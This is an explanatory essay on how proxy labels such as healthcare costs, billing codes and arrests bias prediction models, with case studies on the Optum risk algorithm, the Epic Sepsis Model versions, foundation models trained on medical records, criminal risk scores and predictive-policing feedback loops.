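Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled between the top row and the bottom. The paper describes the models' performance as notably similar, which is a little generous. When the label changes from total costs to chronic conditions, the top group accounts for about a quarter less of the spending and about 40% more of the chronic conditions. A hospital that cares mainly about total spending would notice the difference.

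The often-cited 84% reduction in bias comes from a separate experiment. After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758.

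The 84% is therefore the fall in excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. It does not measure how many more of them would get help, or whether anyone's health improved, because the experiment used past data. The new label still included cost, although PBS described the fix as a switch from financial to biological data. The label also included a prediction of health, so some improvement on a count of chronic conditions was to be expected. The result shows that changing the label, while keeping the same data and training process, could remove most of the measured gap.

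### Did doctors correct the scores?

Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost" and that their conclusions were "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said that hospitals were meant to use cost as one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. This did not satisfy New York's insurance and health regulators, who wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. They called the results unlawful whether intentional or not, and told it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, which covered the letter, also quoted an industry analyst who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it.

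The study offers some evidence on this, because doctors at that hospital had a say in who joined. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. When the researchers simulated picking patients at random within each score band, at the hospital's real enrolment rates, the share was 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected little of the bias there. Other hospitals may do better, and administrative rules also affected enrolment, but the reply needs evidence that doctors elsewhere make up for the scores.

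### Is cost a legitimate target?

Cost has advantages as a label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning. The Society of Actuaries had judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Care management is also partly meant to save money, so a hospital could say that it wants to find expensive patients and that the algorithm finds them.

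This defence works only if expensive patients are the ones the programme saves money on. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money by preventing emergencies. A hospital interested only in its budget should therefore prefer the avoidable-cost label, which captured more avoidable spending than the total-cost label did and also raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Much of the disparity here came from a label that fit even the financial goal poorly.

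A more basic objection, which also applies to health labels, is that neither cost nor sickness is the same as *benefit*, the difference between how a patient would do with the programme and without it. The original study accepted the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will cost a great deal but can gain little from a nurse's phone call. A patient who has just started insulin may cost less and gain more. If benefit does not rise steadily with sickness, equal sickness at the cutoff is not the right standard either, and the fair share of Black patients could be above or below 46.5%.

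Researchers compared two ways of ranking patients among 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State who were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to reduce those visits. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, only 20.4% of the top third overlapped. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer conditions, denied prescriptions or recent trouble affording food.

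After the switch, those clinics had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5. It would be remarkable if reordering a call list halved emergency care, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The health system and the care-management company Waymark chose which clinics switched, without randomising, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The programme reached 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits. If it helped only those patients, the reduction across the whole group would be about 64, not 92.

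The small overlap between the rankings is more certain, and it is enough to show that ranking patients by risk favours different people from ranking them by benefit. But the benefit model also learned from recorded visits. A sick patient who never goes to hospital could still rank low, because the programme would have no visits to prevent.

### Health-care use can also overstate illness

In the Obermeyer study, spending understated the needs of Black patients, but proxies do not always err in that direction. *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models* (Khor, Basu and colleagues, 2022) checked a common method of inferring from treatment patterns whether colorectal cancer has returned against a detailed review of the charts of 175 patients who had had surgery.

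When the method indicated a recurrence, it was right for 90% of White patients, 82% of Black patients and 73% of Hispanic patients. It put the five-year recurrence rate at 55% for Black patients and 57% for Hispanic patients, compared with 43% and 41% in the charts. For White patients, both figures were 37%. The sample included only about 19 Black patients, so the exact rates are uncertain. Part of the reason may be that some patients got their initial treatment late and the method counted it as treatment of a recurrence, which is a plausible mechanism. In the recording formula, delayed care would raise the false-record rate, f, rather than lower the recording rate, r. A developer who assumed that minority patients' records always understate illness, and raised their scores to compensate, would have made this error worse.

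The strongest replication of the original finding is still the developer's own, on 3.7 million patients. Researchers have since used the case mainly to try out methods. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to study which features to include. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) shows with 1,024 patient records that a small sample can be enough to choose the less biased label.

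### What health systems predict now

Cost and use remain the usual targets. Sheth and colleagues report that Medicaid programmes typically enrol 3% to 5% of members and choose them with scores that predict future costs or hospital use. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, an April 2026 opinion piece, Bacaj (2026), an executive at Conifer Health Solutions, which manages care for more than 250 organisations, defends the practice. Bacaj argues that better machine learning lets projected cost serve as "a practical proxy for clinical severity", and that cost correlates strongly with complex needs, while the recording of diagnoses varies widely.

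The point about diagnoses is fair, since a count of conditions also depends on who records them. But the appeal to better prediction is not fair, because the 2019 algorithm also predicted cost well for both groups, and cost was strongly correlated with health there too. The piece does not discuss whether equally sick people cost the same, which is the question that matters.

Payment models are a different case because they forecast spending, which is close to what the records were made for. Medicare pays private insurers more for members whose diagnoses predict higher spending. In 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed recalibrating its model with 2023 diagnoses and 2024 expenditures (CMS, 2026). For 2027, it decided to keep the existing model, which also predicts spending but uses 2018 diagnoses and 2019 expenditures (American Hospital Association, 2026).

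The same problem arises when people use such a model as the standard for finding patients who need care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) described a new AI risk score as more accurate than Medicare's model and suggested that the score could help identify patients for early intervention. Part of the evidence was that members in its high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, compared with $22,219 for the group Medicare's model picked. The new score is therefore better at finding expensive patients, who may also be sicker, but the comparison doesn't show that they are.

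California's health department, DHCS, built a statewide system for Medicaid members as an alternative to tools that focus on cost and use. Its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes separate models that predict physical crises, behavioural health crises and housing insecurity, and others that predict *underuse*, meaning that a person will go without care they appear to need. For example, an adult might go to hospital or an emergency department and then have no primary care visit in the next year. A cost model would tend to score that person as low-risk because they stayed away from care. In the first version of California's system, underuse was one of the main reasons adults were classified as high-risk.

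The labels still come mostly from insurance claims, however, and missing claims are ambiguous. Another underuse outcome is whether an adult with no claims for two years also has none in the third. Some adults in that group cannot get care, and others are healthy. The department did not use the underuse models for people who also have Medicare. It lacked their Medicare claims, so the system would have treated care that Medicare paid for as care that never happened. As of July 2025, the state had not decided whether to require health plans to use the scores.

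## What happens when billing codes and treatment orders stand in for disease?

Some alternatives to cost as a label rely on diagnosis codes, which look closer to illness than payments do but which hospitals assign mainly to get paid. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals, started with billing codes as its label. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model later switched to clinical criteria, and outside researchers have tested both versions.

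### From diagnosis to code

During a hospital stay, doctors write notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. A coder usually reads the notes after the patient has gone home and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which the hospital uses to claim payment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, lists several ways a code can differ from the illness. The code doesn't show when doctors made the diagnosis, and it can stand for a condition they only considered. An emergency patient's codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in.

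Payment rules encourage upcoding, but a real condition can also go uncoded if it doesn't affect the bill. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared codes with lab results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, such as low sodium and high potassium. On average, only 20% of hospital admissions with the abnormal result had the matching code.

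The gap also differed between hospitals. At a children's hospital in Toronto, 810 admissions had severely high potassium, but only 38 had a code for high potassium of any severity, so at most 5% of the severe cases were coded. At Stanford's children's hospital, the figures were 588 and 353, so the rate was at most 60%. Per admission, codes for high potassium were about 22 times as common at Stanford as in Toronto, but severe cases found by blood tests were only 1.7 times as common. Differences in how the two countries fund health care may explain part of this, but the researchers also had to extract the codes from differently structured databases.

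They found little sign of upcoding. On average, 98% of admissions without the abnormal result had no code for it. But sepsis leaves more room for judgement than high potassium, where a blood test can contradict a false code. *Should hospital-onset adult sepsis event surveillance be routine or even mandatory* argues that sepsis codes are unsuitable for comparing hospitals because diagnosis and coding practices vary and keep changing.

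### What version 1 learned to predict

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses information from a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes so that staff can act before sepsis sets in.

The public account of how Epic labelled sepsis cases for its model comes from researchers who tested the model, not from Epic. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians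 recognised, at the time they recognised it. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed were counted in training as not having it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), called the AUC earlier. For every possible alert threshold, the curve plots the share of sick patients who score above it against the share of healthy patients who do. The area under the curve is the share of pairs, one sick patient and one healthy, that the model ranks correctly, so random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and three patients without it score 6, 4 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

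Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to Medicare's, and got 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

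Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do. The company also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

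Epic had a better argument about definitions. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, one of its directors said that a more favourable study, at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, had used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. The definition does seem to matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite another validation in which version 1 reached 0.83 when diagnosis codes determined who had sepsis. A model trained to predict codes should do well on that test. But the two validations covered different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between 0.83 and 0.63.

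### Label leakage

*Label leakage* occurs when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because somebody already knows or suspects the answer. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the score went up when a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them. If the hospital later billed for sepsis, the prediction counted as correct even though the doctor had learned nothing from it.

Leaks can be harder to spot than this. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training data that cover patients with sepsis from admission to onset, but cover everyone else until the end of their stay. In such data, events that tend to happen shortly before discharge, such as weaning a patient off a ventilator, become evidence that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

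In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, to find out how much version 1 depended on clinicians' suspicions. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The signs of treatment they counted were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests, all of which suggest that a clinician suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

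| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Leakage probably doesn't account for all of the final drop, which left version 1's early scores useless for telling patients apart. Hospitals also have less information early on, with a median of 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell by 0.15. The 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much relying on orders added to version 1's drop at this hospital.

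Another validation of version 1, which TechTarget covered, is consistent with this. At the higher, more accurate thresholds, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score was high enough to trigger an alert.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other hospitals had published good results with the same model, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues trace the 44% to a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and they warn that staff may have started to detect milder cases. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as having sepsis and 20 die. If staff start to detect and code another 50 mild cases, and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although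 nobody's outcome has changed.

The evidence on antibiotics is better. MetroHealth randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care, or to the same care with the sepsis warning also sent to a pharmacist. The second group got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist, but it is good evidence that even a mediocre prediction can help when someone is assigned to respond to it.

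Leakage is also common in research models. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. The models reached AUROCs of about 0.97, partly by using codes such as brain death and palliative care, which coders finalise after discharge. A code for a superficial eye injury was also a useful predictor. The researchers suggest that staff are more likely to record minor injuries when a patient is otherwise stable. If so, the model had learned how staff document care rather than how the injury affects survival. The researchers also reviewed 92 published models that used the same public database to predict events within a hospital stay. Of these, 37 used codes from that stay as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it.

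### A new label, and much else that was new

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It was trained on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations representing 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

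The researchers compared versions 1 and 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four large health systems. Staff received alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran silently. Version 2 had the higher AUROC at every system, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

Even the best of these results came with many false alarms. At MetroHealth, where version 2 scored 0.92, about 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, or 180 in every 10,000. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, the model flagged 108 of those 180 encounters and roughly 390 (about 4%) of the other 9,820, so about one in five flagged encounters involved sepsis.

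The improvement may not be due to the better label alone, because Epic changed several other things at the same time. Version 1 adds up weighted inputs, using the same weights in every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, which can pick up more complicated patterns, and each of the four health systems tuned it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among version 1's likely faults and report that Epic addressed such concerns, although version 2's inputs still include medication records. The test also favoured version 2, because the researchers defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, and only version 2 had been trained on that definition.

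To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to train the same type of model twice on the same patients and inputs, once with billing codes as the label and once with Sepsis-3. They could then compare both models' predictions with doctors' review of the charts. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly trained otherwise identical models on cost and on health.

Version 2 depends less on clinicians having already acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients with sepsis it flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

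These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a complete blood count. Such patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers excluded them because version 2 gives reliable scores in the first hour only if a blood count is available, which requires someone to order the test and a laboratory to run it.

### The clinical definition also depends on clinicians

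One Sepsis-3 criterion describes the patient's body: a score that rates how well the organs are working must worsen by at least two points. The other is suspected infection, which researchers infer from what clinicians do. In the four-system study, a patient qualified only if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose had to fall between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.

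Under this definition, as under the billing label, patients whose sepsis nobody suspects are never recorded as having it. If version 2 correctly flagged one of them and staff ignored the alert, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm. An early warning system could do the most good for these patients, but neither label shows how many there are.

Alerts can also create labels. A nurse who sees an alert may ask for a culture and antibiotics, and those orders then count as evidence that the alert was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy. However, they found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. Those earlier alerts are only partly reassuring, because they may have influenced the past records on which the hospitals tuned version 2.

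Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 without showing anyone the scores. They tested it on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system and applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
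| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of patients with sepsis varied by a factor of about 2.5 depending only on the definition, so a hospital checking how many of its alerts are right will get a different answer under each one. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the surveillance definition.

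The study also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found no significant loss of accuracy before treatment began. For Sepsis-3, this is weak evidence because onset was defined as the time of a culture or antibiotics, so discarding the scores after those orders would have removed very little. Lactate tests do not determine onset, and when the researchers kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so leakage may explain only part of the fall. The four-system study timed onset from when a patient first met the full criteria, so the small drop it found is better evidence that version 2 can flag sepsis before clinicians do.

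The timing of the label also matters for treatment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that learned to predict that onset and prompted treatment when it seemed near could therefore prompt it too late. Seven hours may overstate the delay on a real ward, because every case in the survey was sepsis and the clinicians had nothing else to attend to. But some delay is plausible, since a definition that requires organs to have deteriorated will often be met after a good doctor has become worried.

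### Models trained on whole medical records

Developers first train foundation models for medical records without choosing a label. They use the sequence of events in millions of patients' files, including diagnosis codes, test results and prescriptions, and the model learns to fill in hidden events or predict later ones. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks with a smaller number of labelled examples. Many of the recorded events are decisions by doctors and coders, so a model that predicts the next event well has to predict what staff will order and record, as well as how the patient's illness will develop.

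Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that training on raw records can build doctors' testing habits and hospitals' billing practices into the model. A missing test may mean a doctor thought it unnecessary, and a diagnosis may appear only because the bill required it. Any tool that hospitals later build on the model would inherit these patterns. Zheng argues this point without testing it experimentally, and the proposed remedy, which includes finding biased records before training, is still largely a set of hypotheses.

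The closest experimental evidence comes from Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. They tested six models on 14 prediction tasks, using records from more than six million patients. The best models ranked patients more accurately than conventional ones, especially when labelled examples were scarce, and performed more evenly across groups defined by race, gender and use of health care. This is evidence that training on whole records doesn't necessarily worsen disparities, though the outcomes in such tests also come from the records.

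A model trained on Stanford's records lost this advantage at Columbia University's medical centre, where it did consistently worse than the same type of model trained on Columbia's own records, and worse than a conventional model built for each task. Columbia's files contained an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year, compared with 29 at Stanford. The researchers suggest that differences in recording, coding and workflow may be responsible. But the patients also differed, and the researchers could test only one model, and only from Stanford to Columbia. A more direct test would compare patients with the same blood results at two hospitals that code differently, as the children's hospitals in Toronto and Stanford do, and check whether the model's predictions follow the blood results or the codes.

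A model that learns from records does not always copy the coders' mistakes. In *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, a model derived diagnosis codes from patients' records, and these predicted death or rehospitalisation better than the codes people had assigned. Death does not depend on a coder's judgement, and the records evidently contained information about illness that the assigned codes had missed.

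Such a check is harder when clinicians' own diagnoses are the target. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a model trained to imitate clinicians' diagnoses. The paper cautions that the model may have learned their tendency to overlook delirium, heart failure and depression in older patients. In a blinded comparison, clinicians rated its recommendations about as highly as other clinicians' decisions. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but raters who tend to miss the same conditions would be unlikely to notice when the model misses them.

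## What happens when arrests stand in for crime?

Like diagnosis codes, arrest records are easy to obtain but incomplete. An offence leads to an arrest only if somebody notices it, the police hear of it, and officers identify a suspect and decide to take them into custody.

Developers use arrest records for two kinds of prediction. Risk scores estimate whether police will arrest a person again, and judges see them when deciding on bail or a sentence. Crime maps estimate where crime will occur, and police use them to plan patrols. Both can inherit errors from the records, but a map also affects where officers look for crime, and so influences the records used to make the next map.

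### Scores that predict rearrest

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that courts in most US states use risk scores before trial or at sentencing. The scores usually predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, or whether police will arrest them again within a set period, such as two years. Most tools base this prediction partly on earlier arrests or convictions. Arrests can therefore affect a score in two ways, as the label developers fit the tool to and as evidence about the defendant.

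In the best-known dispute about these scores, both sides measured errors against rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White defendants. Critics of the analysis replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that a tool can't in general satisfy both standards when the groups' rearrest rates differ. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) objects that using rearrest as the standard builds in the social biases that separate offending from arrest, the same gap that can make it harmful to add a defendant's neighbourhood as a feature.

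Arrests for drug and traffic offences depend heavily on where police patrol, so researchers often test the scores on violent crime instead. Officers have less discretion over those arrests, and the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in national surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether arrests are a fair sample of violent offences. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

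| Offence | Share of White offenders arrested | Share of Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The lower arrest rate for Black offenders comes mostly from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, Black and White offenders faced similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

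Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in areas where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations, or rule out differences in record-keeping. If some agencies leave out incidents that never led to an arrest, for example, their arrest rates will look too high.

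The researchers also adjusted for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. The odds of arrest were then about 27% higher for White offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. Even these figures are unreliable, because the size and sometimes the direction of the association changed with the set of crimes analysed, so the researchers rightly decline to treat any single number as the effect of race.

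The table covers only crimes that police knew about. A national survey found that victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. If police make an arrest in half of the reported crimes, the recording rate for violent crime is about 20%. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most violence is between people of the same race, so the racial gap in the full recording rate may be smaller than the gap in the table. This could help explain why arrests match victim surveys on average but still misrepresent offending in particular places.

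A risk score applies to individuals, so those local differences matter. Suppose one person in Memphis and another in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing another simple assault that the police learn about. At the two cities' arrest rates, the chance of rearrest is about 10% for the person in Memphis and 22% for the person in Nashville. A score that predicts rearrest perfectly would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as risky. A separate tool for each city would avoid this comparison, but most places have too little data to build one.

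The type of crime also affects the chance of arrest. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 29% of rapes and 63% of aggravated assaults. A score for violent rearrest will therefore tend to understate the risk from sex offenders, which could lead a judge to be too lenient.

### How much error reaches the scores?

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the effect on the scores. They drew 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and used the published formulas to calculate four scores for each. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, one from a Virginia pretrial tool and one from a British reconviction scale. They first compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records, and found little difference in their scores.

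They then estimated the offences that had not led to an arrest. National surveys ask people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and ask victims about other crimes and whether an arrest followed. The researchers used these surveys to calculate an arrest rate for each group and type of offence, then divided the number of arrests by that rate. If police arrest 10% of offenders in one group and 5% in another, 100 arrests imply 1,000 offences in the first group and 2,000 in the second. The researchers assigned the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests, and compared people again.

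| Score | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The figures are in percentage points of each score's range, with Black people scoring higher. On the six-point scale of the Public Safety Assessment, a gap of 7.1 is about a third of a point. The gap arises because the tools count arrests, and a Black person and a White person with equal estimated offences tend to have unequal arrest records.

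The direction of this result follows almost directly from the surveys, in which Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving. The simulation adds an estimate of its size, which rests on strong assumptions. The arrest rates are national, while the defendants come from one Texas county. The main results also assume that every estimated offence was committed by someone who already had an arrest record. When Zilka and colleagues replaced that assumption with an estimate, the gaps shrank slightly. The choice of tool generally mattered more than the simulation's settings. The results for Hispanic defendants were too unstable to be useful.

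This seems to contradict Fogliato and colleagues, who found higher arrest rates for White offenders, but the two studies emphasise different crimes. Police find drug offences mainly by looking for them, but usually learn of a robbery from the victim. The gap was also smaller for the Public Safety Assessment's violent-arrest score than for its any-arrest score, as expected if drug and driving offences cause much of the distortion. A developer therefore can't fix these scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for race.

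Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed extensive research on racial differences in arrest but found little that measures how much algorithmic bias those differences produce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that studies of the tools' accuracy often use rearrest or a new conviction as the outcome. According to the review, the tools have predictive power, but the evidence is too weak to establish which are the most reliable or how they would perform elsewhere.

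A biased score changes a sentence only if it influences the judge. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia which found that judges' adoption of a risk tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and found no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. Nobody knows how much those judges considered the scores.

### The Oakland simulation

Crime maps predict events in places, so they need no information about individuals. The most widely studied system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. Its algorithm came from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes and assumes that a recorded crime makes another crime nearby more likely for a while:

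expected crime rate today = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × days since each past crime)

Here μ is the box's background rate, θ is the expected number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a crime initially adds 0.02 to the expected daily count, and this increase halves about every seven days. The software recommends patrols in the boxes with the highest rates.

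Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this algorithm would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey, without police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents whose characteristics match the city's census figures, to estimate the number of drug users in every part of Oakland.

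Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-White and many had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm's patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

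In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find more crime. Whenever the algorithm chose a location, they increased the number of crimes recorded there by 20% and added those records to the data used for later predictions. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

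The survey is a better guide to drug use than arrests are, but it has faults. People may hide drug use from a survey, though they have more reason to hide it from the police. The survey also places drug users where they live, though some use or sell drugs elsewhere. These faults could change the map, but they are unlikely to account for a 200-fold difference. The researchers assumed the 20% increase, and the strength of the loop depends on it.

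### A feedback loop with two areas

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a model of a city that has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. The mix of balls in an urn represents both the city's crime data and its patrol plan. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

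Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The mix eventually settles, but every result from nearly all red to nearly all black is equally likely. Early luck determines where the patrols go, because the officer learns about an area only by going there. If the urn instead starts with a long history of incidents, it stays near its initial mix. Oakland's two areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. If crime were identical in both, an urn that started with one ball per incident would stay close to 62% for the first area indefinitely.

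Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then receive 11/21, or about 52%, of the patrols. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, about 52% of the new balls will be black at first. But as black balls accumulate, the officer visits B more often and adds still more of them. Once the urn is 60% black, about 62% of new balls are black, and once it is 90% black, about 91% are. The share of black is always higher among the new balls than in the urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the officer goes only to B.

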